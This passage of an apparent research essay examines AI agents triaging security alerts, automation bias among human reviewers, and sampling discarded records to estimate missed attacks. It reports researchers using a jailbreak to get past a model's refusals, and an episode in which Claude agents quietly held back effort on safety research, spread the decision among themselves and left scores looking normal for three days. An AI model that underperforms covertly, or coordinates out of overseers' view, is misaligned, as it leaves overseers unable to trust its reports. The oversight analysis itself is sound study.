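An empty search result may mean that nothing else happened, or that the agent searched the wrong machine or the wrong hour. In this test, empty results were almost worthless as evidence that an alert was harmless. Of the alerts that agents closed after finding no records, 82% were harmless, the same share as in the whole sample. In a real SOC, where nearly every alert is harmless, closing alerts on this basis would seem correct almost every time. Longer investigations did not fix the problem. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty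 and 11.9% when two did.

Asking an agent to review its own verdicts made them less accurate. With Self-Refine, the agent changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 and making 79 correct ones wrong. It caught six fewer attacks and raised 57 more false alarms than before the review. In 74 of the 95 changes, the agent had not retrieved any new records, so it was mostly reinterpreting what it had already read. With Chain-of-Verification, the agent corrected 25 verdicts and made 132 correct ones wrong, and the number of attacks caught fell from 121 to 67. METR saw a similar result when it asked for a second opinion on the malicious code change.

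The agents also did not investigate more thoroughly before closing an alert than before escalating it, even though nobody would check the alerts they closed. They ran about the same number of searches either way, and four of the five approaches had found less before closing. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 searches that returned records before closing and 1.24 before escalating. This partly repeats the first problem, since agents often closed alerts because they had found little. None of the five designs required a fuller search before closing.

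### AIDA: a higher bar for closing

Tsegai and colleagues then designed AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis), which divides the work among three AI roles and an ordinary program. One of their examples is an alert about an employee's mail account, which had seven successful logins from one internal address within three minutes.

1. **Gathering evidence.** A model called the Strategist decides what to look up. The program runs each search and writes the result in a ledger, where entries can be added but never changed. The ledger distinguishes between a search that found records, one that found none and one that failed to run.
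2. **Committing to a verdict.** After at most five searches, the Strategist must propose a verdict and cite the ledger entries that support it. In the example, it proposed escalating the alert with 95% confidence, because the logins looked automated.
3. **Challenging it.** The Adversary, a separate run of the model, sees the verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning, so it is less likely to adopt the same framing. It objected that the ledger showed no failed logins and no outside address, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same.
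4. **Judging.** A third run, the Judge, weighs the verdict and the challenge against the evidence. It may close an alert only if the evidence positively explains the activity as harmless or the investigation was complete enough to justify closing. An empty search is not sufficient. If something important is missing, the Judge can order another round, up to a total of three. Here it closed the alert, correctly.

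On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA closed seven of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%, and escalated 12 harmless ones. Attacks made up 18.0% of the sample, and AIDA sent 18.4% of alerts to people, nearly all of them attacks. It made about twice as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one. It took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents per alert, which would come to about $1,500 a day at the supercomputing centre.

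Empty searches remained a weak point. Ten of AIDA's 225 attack investigations included an empty search, and AIDA closed four of those ten alerts, compared with three of the other 215.

#### Which part of AIDA helped

The challenge and judgment steps did not help AIDA catch more attacks. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, always to close a harmless alert that the Strategist had wanted to escalate. It never escalated an attack that the Strategist had wanted to close, and it never ordered a second round when the model was GPT-4.1. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the Strategist alone and the complete system each caught 50. The complete system raised one false alarm instead of five, but used more than five times as many tokens.

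The higher recall therefore seems to come mostly from how the Strategist investigates. It is instructed to treat closing an alert as the riskier decision and to try other searches when the first ones find little. It is also told that when someone scans a server, the alert text may be the only evidence. The researchers adjusted the instructions for AIDA's roles using 170 other alerts from the same four days, which may have given AIDA an advantage. Testing Direct-Prompt with the same instructions would be useful, since they are easy to add.

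The results also depend heavily on the model. With the same design and instructions, Gemma4 31B caught all 54 attack alerts and Llama 3.1 8B caught five, although more than a third of Gemma's escalations were false alarms. A SOC should repeat the test before switching to a cheaper model.

### Four of the five rarest alerts

Two kinds of reconnaissance accounted for 220 of the 225 attack alerts, with 126 from directory scanning and 94 from WordPress scanning. Three more came from scans of other services, and two from the intruder's use of sudo, a command that runs programs with administrator rights.

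| Kind of attack alert | Number | Caught by Direct-Prompt | Caught by AIDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directory scanning | 126 | 86 | 124 |
| WordPress scanning | 94 | 47 | 93 |
| Service scanning and administrator rights | 5 | 1 | 1 |

AIDA missed 1.4% of attack alerts of common kinds and four of the five alerts (80%) of rare kinds. On the rare kinds, it did no better than the simplest approach. Tsegai and colleagues rightly say that five alerts are too few to draw a conclusion from, and the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. Three of AIDA's seven misses were also nearly impossible to identify from the alert itself, because the same log line appeared elsewhere in harmless activity. But the overall miss rate of 3.1% is almost no guide to performance on rare events either, since it would have been only 3.6% if AIDA had missed all five.

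A program that escalated every alert from two detection rules for web server errors and closed the rest would have scored better than AIDA. Those two rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless alerts in the sample, so the program would have missed only five attack alerts and raised no false alarms. Nobody could have known this in advance, and the agents had to work from the evidence. Still, a system can evidently get an excellent score on this benchmark without being able to recognise an unusual attack.

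The repetition also means that the earlier miss rates may overstate the problem. All 220 scanning alerts came from one intruder's campaign, and an analyst may need only one of them to discover it. Direct-Prompt closed 40% of the attack alerts but still escalated 133 scanning alerts. However, some steps, such as gaining administrator rights, raise only one or two alerts, and if those are closed, no others will reveal the step. Testers should therefore report recall for each kind of attack, and count an attack as caught if at least one of its alerts reached a person in time.

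The researchers also ran AIDA on a second recording with more varied attacks, including password cracking and data theft. Of the 337 alerts, 20 were attacks, and AIDA caught 19 of them with two false alarms. This is encouraging, but 20 is a small number, and the report does not break them down by kind. In the one miss, the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in the records, so it found only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge accepted this incomplete evidence.

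### From test scores to a real queue

*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested an investigation agent built at Amazon Web Services. The researchers used real cloud accounts to recreate 129 patterns from past incidents and had a language model write variations, for a total of 794 cases. The agent dismissed 14 of the 475 attacks (2.9%) and escalated 85 of the 319 harmless cases (26.6%).

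The researchers compare this with experienced analysts, who catch 85% to 90% of attacks and reject 70% to 80% of false alarms, according to operational data. The comparison is rough because the analysts did not work on the same cases. Their true detection rate may also be lower, since operational data includes only the misses that someone later discovered.

The agent often reached the right verdict without finding most of the evidence. For each attack, security engineers had listed facts beyond the text of the alert that a good investigation should uncover. The agent found 42% of these facts for unauthorised access and 18% for malicious files. The figure for malicious files is low partly because the agent could read only the log of account-level actions, which does not show what happens inside a machine. An analyst who relies on the agent's report could therefore know that an attack took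 place but not how far it went.

About 60% of the cases in SIR-Bench were attacks, which is nothing like a real queue. In a queue of 10,000 alerts with ten attacks among them, the same rates would give

10 × 461/475 = 9.7 attacks caught

9,990 × 85/319 ≈ 2,660 harmless alerts escalated

Because of the base-rate problem, only about one escalated alert in 275 would be a real attack. At the vendor survey's average of 75 minutes each, investigating all the escalated alerts would take 84 working weeks. The agent would still have removed almost three-quarters of the queue.

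An ordinary SOC would probably see fewer false alarms than that, because the researchers designed the harmless cases to look suspicious. In ALERT-BENCH, where many of the harmless alerts were routine mail logins, AIDA escalated only 1.2% of all harmless alerts.

A third benchmark, from *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026), gave the agents an easier task. Each of its 135 alerts came with the network traffic recording needed to judge it, so the agents did not have to find the right records. In the larger of two sets, GPT-5 caught 48 of 50 attacks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught all 50. In the smaller set, all four models tested, including the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, caught four of five attacks. GPT-5 raised no false alarms on the 80 harmless alerts, while Claude raised seven.

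These models are newer than GPT-4.1, which may explain part of the difference. But the result also fits the finding that agents make mistakes mainly when their searches return nothing. In the same benchmark's longer investigations, each with several questions about an incident, the best model answered every question correctly in only eight of 25 cases.

The table applies each system's rates to the queue of 10,000 alerts.

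| System and benchmark | Attacks caught (of 10) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 9,990) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's agent, SIR-Bench | 9.7 | 2,660 |
| AIDA, ALERT-BENCH | 9.7 | 117 |
| Direct-Prompt, ALERT-BENCH | 6.0 | 10 |
| GPT-5, SIABench (Jajodia and colleagues) | 9.5 | 0 |

These figures are not forecasts, and they can't be used to rank systems tested on different benchmarks. The zero for GPT-5 comes from a test on 80 harmless alerts. A system that wrongly escalates 3.7% of harmless alerts, or about 370 in this queue, would still have a one in twenty chance of escalating none of those 80. The first column assumes that the ten attacks resemble those in the benchmark. If they instead resembled the five rare alerts in ALERT-BENCH, AIDA's result on those five suggests that it would catch two of the ten rather than 9.7.

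GPT-5 sometimes rejected Jajodia and colleagues' security tasks as policy violations, so they also had to use a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety training. If a model refuses to investigate an alert, the SOC's software should send that alert to a person.

### How sure to be before closing an alert

Closing an alert should require more evidence than escalating it, because the two mistakes have very different costs. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is real, *M* the cost of missing an attack and *R* the cost of having a person review the alert. On average, closing is cheaper only if

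*p* × *M* < *R*, or *p* < *R* / *M*

If a review costs $100 and a missed attack costs $1 million, an agent should close an alert only when the chance of an attack is below one in 10,000. An agent that closes any alert that is "probably harmless" could be using a threshold of one in two, which is 5,000 times too high.

People don't have to read every alert. At the supercomputing centre, the average alert had about a one in 13,000 chance of coming from a successful attack, which is below the threshold. With these costs, it would be reasonable to close an alert that has nothing unusual about it. But the margin is small, so an alert should go to a person if any detail makes it at least twice as likely as the average to come from a successful attack.

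Language models are unlikely to estimate such small probabilities accurately, so specifying what counts as grounds for closing an alert is more practical. AIDA's two grounds are a good start. For a positive explanation, the agent should have to cite the record that provides it, such as a maintenance ticket or the address of a known scanner. For a complete investigation, it should have to list the machines, accounts and hours it searched. Software can then block the closure of any alert whose cited searches all failed or came back empty. This check can't verify whether a ticket explains the activity, but it would have prevented the 211 closures of attack alerts that were based on no records.

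It would also have stopped 937 correct closures of harmless alerts. Those alerts would need either more searching or a person's time, which is scarcer. If the SOC has too few analysts, attacks may still be missed under a stricter rule for the AI, because tired people close the escalated alerts quickly or never open them. A SOC should therefore work out how many escalations its analysts can investigate properly before it decides how strict to be. Even then, analysts may dismiss the alerts that reach them, as Target's team did. The next section covers how people respond to AI verdicts, including in a Microsoft trial with human analysts.

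## How people respond when the AI reports nothing wrong

Reviewers can catch an AI's misses only if they are willing to disagree with it. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) measured how often security analysts do so when an AI agent wrongly labels a malicious email harmless. Analysts who saw the wrong label missed the email 46% of the time, while analysts who judged emails from the same pool without AI missed 17%.

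### Microsoft's phishing trial

Employees of a large company can report hundreds or thousands of suspicious emails a week, most of them harmless. Microsoft's agent closes the reports it judges harmless and passes the rest to analysts with a verdict and a short explanation. Bono, who works for Microsoft, recruited 167 outside security analysts and gave each 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported. The analysts could open a folder of screenshots, text, links and disarmed attachments for each email before deciding whether the email was malicious.

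Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups. The control group (52 people) saw the emails in random order and heard nothing about AI. The "Aware" group (56) saw the agent's verdict next to each email and could open a file explaining it. The five emails labelled malicious came first in their queue, then the 20 labelled harmless. The "Blind" group (59) saw the emails in the same order, without labels or explanations.

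The agent had judged all 93 emails in the collection correctly, so Bono had to invent errors. To create a false all-clear, Bono changed the verdict on a malicious email to harmless and attached an explanation based on a harmless email of the same kind. A fake Microsoft 365 message, for example, got the explanation for a genuine one. Each queue contained one false all-clear and one harmless email falsely labelled malicious.

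Bono told the Aware group that about 95% of the agent's "harmless" verdicts were correct. With 20 such verdicts in the queue, these analysts had good reason to expect one to be wrong. The table shows how often each group called an email malicious. The control group never saw the labels.

| The email was | The label was | Aware group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
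| Harmless | Malicious (false) | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious | Harmless (false) | 54% | 83% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 14% | 35% |

Only the differences in the last two rows are statistically significant (p = 0.001 and 0.009). Each analyst saw one false all-clear, so the 46% who missed it were about 26 of 56 people, and the 17% were about nine of 52. With groups this small, the true gap could plausibly be from about 12 to 46 percentage points.

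### Why the analysts agreed with the label

People tend to rely on an automated system instead of checking for themselves, which psychologists call automation bias. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) found that, in a simulated flight task, people with a very reliable but imperfect monitoring aid missed events that the aid did not point out, and monitored worse than people with no aid. Experience helps only partly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong, compared with 80% and 20% for the least experienced.

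In Microsoft's trial, the label seems to have changed the analysts' threshold more than their ability. They called fewer emails malicious whether or not the label was correct. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such judgments, separates the two effects. It measures the ability to tell two kinds of item apart as

*d′* = *z*(share of malicious emails flagged) − *z*(share of harmless emails flagged)

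where *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A person who guesses has a *d′* of zero. For the emails in the last two rows of the table, *d′* comes to about 1.3 for the control group and 1.2 for the Aware group, which is nearly the same. But the Aware group needed much stronger evidence before they called an email malicious.

Some of that caution made sense under the trial's rules. Analysts earned four points for each malicious email they classified correctly and one point for each harmless one, so calling an email malicious earned more points on average whenever the chance that it was malicious exceeded 20%, which was also the actual share of malicious emails in the queue. For an email labelled harmless, the chance was only 5%, so analysts needed evidence nearly five times as strong to reach that threshold. An analyst who maximised her points would also have missed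 more of the falsely cleared emails.

At work, a missed attack can cost thousands of times as much as a false alarm, so the same habit could be expensive. The trial also rewarded speed. Analysts who worked in good faith earned $35 to $85, depending on their combined rank for speed and accuracy.

The order of the emails may also have contributed. In the Aware group's queue, the false all-clear always came after the first five emails, among 19 harmless ones, while in the control group's queue it could come anywhere. The Blind group had the same order as the Aware group but no labels, so its results could separate the effect of the order from that of the labels, but Bono compares only the Aware and control groups on this point.

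The exact size of the effect is somewhat uncertain because the errors were artificial. Bono made them from emails that the agent had recognised as malicious. Emails that really fool the agent are probably harder for people too, so unaided analysts might miss more than 17% of them. On the other hand, the agent's own explanation for a real mistake might be more persuasive than one taken from another email.

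### What the agent improved

With the agent's help, analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. That figure assumes the agent makes no errors and analysts never see the emails it clears. The gain is 3.1 times when 20% of the emails in the queue are malicious, instead of about 12%, and the agent has 80% precision and recall. In both cases, Bono attributes about 83% of the gain to removing the cleared emails from the queue and 17% to the verdicts and explanations.

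The analysts also became much more precise. When control analysts called an email malicious, they were right 42% of the time. This rose to 88% when the less accurate agent chose which emails they saw, and to 100% with the error-free agent, because there were no harmless emails left for them to flag.

Bono also found that analysts did not automatically accept the agent's verdict when it labeled an email malicious. They rejected nearly half of the false malicious labels and spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group did, at about 2.8 minutes each instead of 1.9. (The published table gives these times in seconds, but its totals add up only if they are minutes.) The finding is reassuring, but the trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The false malicious labels raised agreement by six points, and the true effect could be as large as about 25 points.

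### Should people see what the agent clears?

Bono concludes that analysts should not see the emails the agent clears, and Microsoft's product already works this way. Reviewing these emails takes a lot of time and, in Bono's view, adds little protection, because analysts who see them mostly agree with the agent.

The control group caught 83% of the falsely cleared emails, so people can find them. Showing reviewers the AI's verdict causes much of the drop in the review's usefulness, which is a good reason to hide it.

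The trial's figures allow a rough comparison of the options. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, of which 118 are malicious, and the agent has 80% precision and recall. It flags 118 emails, of which 94 are malicious, and clears 882, of which 24 are malicious.

| What analysts see | Malicious emails found (of 118) | Hours spent on cleared emails | Cleared harmless emails wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
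| Flagged emails only | 83 | 0 | 0 |
| All emails, with the agent's labels | 96 | 26 | 120 |
| All emails, with labels only on flagged ones | 103 | 35 | 300 |

Bono is right that checking cleared emails takes a lot of analyst time. Analysts need about four minutes to find each malicious email in the flagged group and roughly two hours to find each one among the cleared emails. Few SOCs would review every email at that rate, and doing so would be infeasible for logs in which one record in 100,000 is a red flag. Still, finding 13 to 20 malicious emails on top of 83 is a real gain in protection.

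The main objection to hiding the cleared emails is that overall recall then can't exceed the agent's. If the agent catches 80% of malicious emails and analysts confirm 88% of those, overall recall is 70%, compared with 79% for the control group. Bono reports that this difference is not statistically significant and concludes that the productivity gains come with "no protection costs". That conclusion is stronger than the data support. After an adjustment for experience, recall was four points lower with the agent, and a p-value of 0.497 corresponds to a plausible range from about 16 points lower to 8 points higher. The trial was also meant to test whether recall would stay within a narrow band, such as three points either way, but it was too small to do so.

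A second objection is that the agent's recall can change over time. Suppose attackers discover a style of email that the agent tends to clear, and its recall falls from 80% to 40%. The analysts' queue gets shorter, but most of the emails in it are still malicious, so attacks seem to have declined. Anthropic's disabled classifier caused a similar absence of alerts on the contractor platforms. If nobody reads cleared emails, the SOC may learn of the problem only when an attack succeeds.

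Bono chose 80% for the simulated agent because it closely matches Microsoft's internal measurements on large random samples. Someone at Microsoft must have checked emails that the agent cleared, since recall can't be measured from the flagged ones alone. This suggests a reasonable compromise in which a SOC keeps cleared emails out of the daily queue but has analysts judge a random sample of them without seeing the agent's verdict. The next section explains how large the sample must be.

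### People miss more when red flags are rare

Removing the label solves only part of the problem, because people also miss more targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated it in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005) by having people look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

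People searching for rare targets give up sooner. In Wolfe and colleagues' experiment, they often stopped searching in less time than it usually took to find a tool. They also become less willing to report a target when they are unsure. *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), by Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues, found that rarity mainly changed how sure people had to be before reporting a target, rather than how well they could tell targets from other objects. The label in Microsoft's trial appears to have had a similar effect.

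The 2007 experiments also tested ways to shift people's threshold, and several failed. Short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback on every answer did help people keep a better threshold when they returned to searching for rare targets without feedback. Airports use planted cases partly for this reason, as a later section explains.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that people often see the target but press the wrong button out of habit. When people could correct their previous answer, they caught many of these mistakes. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found in *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed* that people still often missed rare targets in harder searches, such as simulated baggage screening. An undo button is easy to add and worth having, but it won't help a reviewer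 who never noticed the anomaly.

The effect also occurs among radiologists in clinical practice. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

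The evidence from radiology is mixed. Gur, Rockette and colleagues (2003), in *Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment*, varied the share of abnormal chest images between 2% and 28% and found no significant effect on how well readers distinguished them from normal ones. This does not necessarily contradict the other studies. If rarity mainly changes readers' threshold for reporting an abnormality, their measured ability to distinguish the images would change little even if they reported fewer abnormalities.

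Most of this research uses images, but overseers mostly read text. *Hacking the Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) is closer to their work. Participants handled 300 emails in a simulated office job, and attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate.

Triage concentrates the red flags on the reviewer's page and makes them even rarer everywhere else. On the Monday report, six of the 20 items are real red flags, so the reviewer has good reason to stay alert. The other 999,980 entries contain only four, so anyone who browses them will see almost nothing but harmless records that the AI has already passed over. The failed remedies suggest that telling this reader to be more careful would probably achieve little.

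### Three days before anyone read the notebook

People in Microsoft's trial did look at the emails. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* describes an experiment in which the researchers mostly watched scores and summaries, and for three days they did not notice that their AI agents had stopped doing part of the job.

*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* describes several Claude agents that were looking for training data that would appear harmless to monitors but make a model misbehave. The agents shared a notebook and submitted their datasets to an automatic scoring program. The researchers rarely interacted with the agents directly and followed their progress through the scores, datasets and summaries.

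One agent became uneasy about creating data designed to get past safety monitoring. It acknowledged in its reasoning that this was legitimate research in a controlled setting, but decided to stop looking for new techniques and only refine existing ones. It recorded this decision in the notebook, and other agents read the entry and made the same decision. The scores still looked normal because the refined techniques also produced datasets that the program could score.

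After three days, someone thought progress was slower than expected and opened the notebook. The agents had written down their decision there in plain language, and the researchers could have opened the file at any time.

Mowshowitz thinks this was a failure of process, and perhaps of trust, more than of Claude's alignment. The task had an obvious harmful use, so some reluctance was understandable, but an agent that refuses should be free to say so openly. That reading is fair and suggests a practical fix. If the agents had been able to report "I am declining this part of the task", and software had put every such report on the researchers' page, nobody would have needed to find the refusal in a notebook.

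Anthropic was more troubled by how the episode had escaped notice. The agents had held back effort on safety research, and the behaviour had spread from one agent to others. If future agents do the same without writing down their reasons, it will be much harder to find out why progress has slowed.

The episode also tests Anthropic's argument in the report that people would probably limit the harm from models that quietly underperform across many tasks, partly because researchers remain sceptical and would notice a severe delay in a project. Someone did notice here, and three days is not long. But that person had some idea of how fast the work should go. An overseer with no such expectation would have had only the scores, which gave no reason to look further. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* similarly argues that only a visible anomaly triggers scepticism.

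### Ways to present the results

An overseer who can't read everything can still choose what reviewers see first. Researchers have tested several ways to do this, though mostly with small groups and on tasks other than reading logs.

#### Hiding the verdict until the reader has judged

In one design, the reviewer records her own judgment before seeing the AI's verdict, and may then change her mind. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this design and two similar ones, one that made people wait for the AI's suggestion and one that showed it only on request. In a study of 199 people making decisions about food, the designs together reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation. However, people liked these designs less, and they mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

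Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the same order with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* Those who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They took no longer overall. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. The method therefore makes reviewers more independent without necessarily making them more accurate. Independence is most valuable for checking all-clears, where the reviewer's main task is to find what the AI missed.

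In Microsoft's trial, analysts without labels took about 57 minutes for the queue, compared with about 50 for those with labels, and the difference was not statistically significant. Judging an email without the label therefore takes little extra time. The added work comes mainly from opening cleared emails at all, so reviewing without labels suits a sample of them better than the whole discarded pile.

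#### Showing the evidence before the conclusion

Adding an explanation to a verdict is the more common approach, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

The type of explanation also matters. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four ways of explaining an AI's recommendation about a security alert. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 alerts, four with each type of explanation.

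| Explanation | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar only | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
| Two or three sentences of reasoning | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
| What would change the verdict | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Confidence bar, with reasoning on request | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

The written reasoning was the fastest to use, but novices sometimes accepted it uncritically. Participants described the third type as the clearest way to test the AI's logic. It stated, for example, that the AI would have given the alert lower priority if the address had not been on a threat list. The difference in accuracy between the last two types was not significant.

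Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that the sample is small. The study also had no comparison group working without AI and gives no separate results for alerts the AI got wrong. It therefore shows which explanations helped people decide correctly overall, but not which would help them catch a false all-clear.

The most promising result comes from leaving out the AI's recommendation. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), Gajos and Mamykina gave people facts relevant to a choice about food without telling them what to choose. These people made more accurate decisions and learned more about the subject than people without help. People who received a recommendation along with the explanation also made better decisions, but they did not learn. In security, an overseer could have the AI list what it checked and found, and let the reviewer draw the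 conclusion.

One of the agent's explanations in Microsoft's trial shows why the order may matter. The agent concluded that an email was harmless and only later mentioned that the sender had never written to the recipient before and that the reputation of the sender's domain was unknown. It then dismissed both facts because other evidence suggested the email was legitimate. A reviewer who saw the two facts first might well reach the same conclusion, but she could consider them before knowing the agent's answer.

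Bono's method of creating false all-clears also suggests a test for such explanations. An explanation written for one email could pass as an explanation of another because it contained nothing specific to the first. An AI's reason for clearing a record is weak if it would fit a malicious record of the same kind equally well. Rajhans recommends that the display include evidence against the verdict and known blind spots, such as a type of device missing from the AI's training data.

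#### Mixing in random raw records

*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* advises people who delegate long tasks to open randomly chosen raw outputs and logs rather than rely on examples the model picked. None of the trials above tested this, but it would probably have helped in the notebook episode. If, say, a third of the agents' transcripts had mentioned the decision to stop looking for new techniques, five random transcripts would have had an 87% chance of including at least one that did.

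As with Anthropic's sampled monitoring, a few random entries on the Monday page would almost never include a single rare event. Reading them could still teach the reviewer what ordinary records look like and reveal a widespread problem that nobody had told the AI to look for. The page should show these entries without the AI's verdict and mix them with the flagged ones, so that her judgment stays independent. If they appeared under a heading such as "no issues found", she would know the expected answer before reading them.

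## Estimating misses by sampling the discarded records

To estimate how many red flags a pipeline has missed, an overseer can draw a random sample from the discarded pile and have people read it in full. Lawyers call this an elusion test, because it looks for documents that eluded the search. It works well when a few per cent of the discarded records matter. When only one in 100,000 matters, finding no red flags is weak evidence unless people have read most of the pile.

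### Elusion tests in lawsuits

In American lawsuits, each side has to hand over relevant documents, and keywords or software usually decide which documents its lawyers read. The "null set" is the legal name for the discarded pile. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, define elusion as the share of the unreviewed documents that are relevant. If searchers found *F* relevant documents, and a pile of *N* documents has an elusion rate of *e*, then

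recall = *F* / (*F* + *e N*)

Blair and Maron (1985) exposed a failed search by lawyers who believed they had found 75% of the documents about a train accident. Blair and Maron could not learn the true figure from the search results, so they estimated it by statistical sampling and blind evaluation, as Blair (1986) explains in *Full Text Retrieval*.

Courts took up the method much later. In *City of Rockford*, a 2018 case, a judge required the parties to test a random sample of the documents that their keywords had not matched, and found the burden reasonable, according to e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)*. The Ediscovery Bulletin (2016) had objected to such tests, counting elusion among the "rituals" that put lawyers off using machine learning and arguing that the best search methods did not need it. A good method may well find more documents than a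 bad one that is tested, but without a sample nobody knows how well it did in a particular case.

*There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from the e-discovery specialists' association ACEDS, explains that elusion tests became popular partly because relevant documents can be so rare that a random sample of the whole collection contains too few to estimate recall. An elusion rate is easier to estimate, but converting it into recall brings back the same difficulty. A patent dispute between Deal Genius and O2COOL illustrates this.

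Deal Genius searched its emails and produced 54 documents. It then read a random sample of 2,397 of the 590,706 documents in its null set and found two that were relevant, an elusion rate of 0.08%. Philip Favro, whom the court had appointed to settle disputes between the parties, applied this rate to the null set, which had since grown to 662,502 documents, and estimated that about 530 relevant ones remained (Favro's *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute Re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*, 2023). Because the sample contained only two relevant documents, the true number could plausibly be from about 70 to 2,000.

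If the estimate of 530 missed documents is right, the search that produced 54 documents had a recall of 9%. Counting the more than 2,000 documents that Deal Genius had handed over in the wider dispute as well brings recall close to 80%. The elusion rate is 0.08% in both cases. Favro cites Grossman and Cormack's warning that a low elusion rate can mislead because it does not account for how many documents the search found.

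O2COOL then proposed one more search term, which matched 28 documents, all of them relevant and none of them in the sample. This is only weak evidence against the elusion test, because the sample contained about one document in 246, and a perfectly random sample of that size had an 89% chance of missing all 28. Favro considered it a reason to doubt the test. The resulting decision was still sensible, because it only required Deal Genius to review the 50 documents that another search term had turned up. Once someone has an idea of what is missing, finding it takes much less work with a targeted search than with a random sample.

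### What a clean sample rules out

Favro writes that lawyers typically sample 1,000 to 2,400 documents, which gives a margin of error of two percentage points. That is adequate when relevant documents are common. But in a pile of a million records, that margin is 20,000 records, which is too wide for an overseer who may be worried about three.

A sample with no red flags at all gives a tighter limit than this margin suggests. If a share *p* of the pile are red flags, the chance that *n* randomly drawn records include none is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

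*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the formula for small drug trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. One of their examples is cisplatin, a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take it with a protective treatment and none loses hearing, researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. Seven patients are enough because 31% is such a high rate. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding from limited data that a treatment is harmless.

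Now suppose that a pipeline receives a million records and sends 2,000 of them to people, who find 20 red flags. An overseer draws 3,000 records at random from the other 998,000, and careful readers find nothing. The upper bound on the rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000), or about one in 1,000. Across the pile, that allows

998,000 × 0.000998 ≈ 1,000 missed red flags

Recall could therefore be as low as 20 / 1,020, or 2%. It could also be 100%, and the sample can hardly distinguish between the possibilities in between:

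| Red flags left in the pile | Recall | Chance that a sample of 3,000 contains none |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 99% |
| 20 | 50% | 94% |
| 100 | 17% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 5% |

A pipeline that missed five out of six red flags would pass this test three times out of four.

In a large lawsuit, the same clean sample could be a very good result. If lawyers had found 50,000 relevant documents, missing another 1,000 in the discarded pile would still leave recall at 98%. In oversight, the sample is weak evidence because people found only 20 red flags, far fewer than the number of misses it can't rule out.

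### How much of the pile people must read

To support a claim of 90% recall, the overseer has to rule out three or more misses, since 20 found and two missed is 91%, but 20 found and three missed is 87%. If people read a share *f* of the pile, the chance that they see none of three red flags is about (1 − *f*)³. For this to be 5% or less,

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) = 63%

People would have to read about 630,000 records and find nothing. The next table gives the same calculation for other targets, assuming each record takes five seconds to read.

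| Recall to support with 95% confidence | Misses to rule out | Share of the pile to read | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21 or more | 13% | 184 hours |
| 80% | 6 or more | 39% | 545 hours |
| 90% | 3 or more | 63% | 875 hours |
| 95% | 2 or more | 78% | 1,076 hours |
| 100% | 1 or more | 95% | 1,317 hours |

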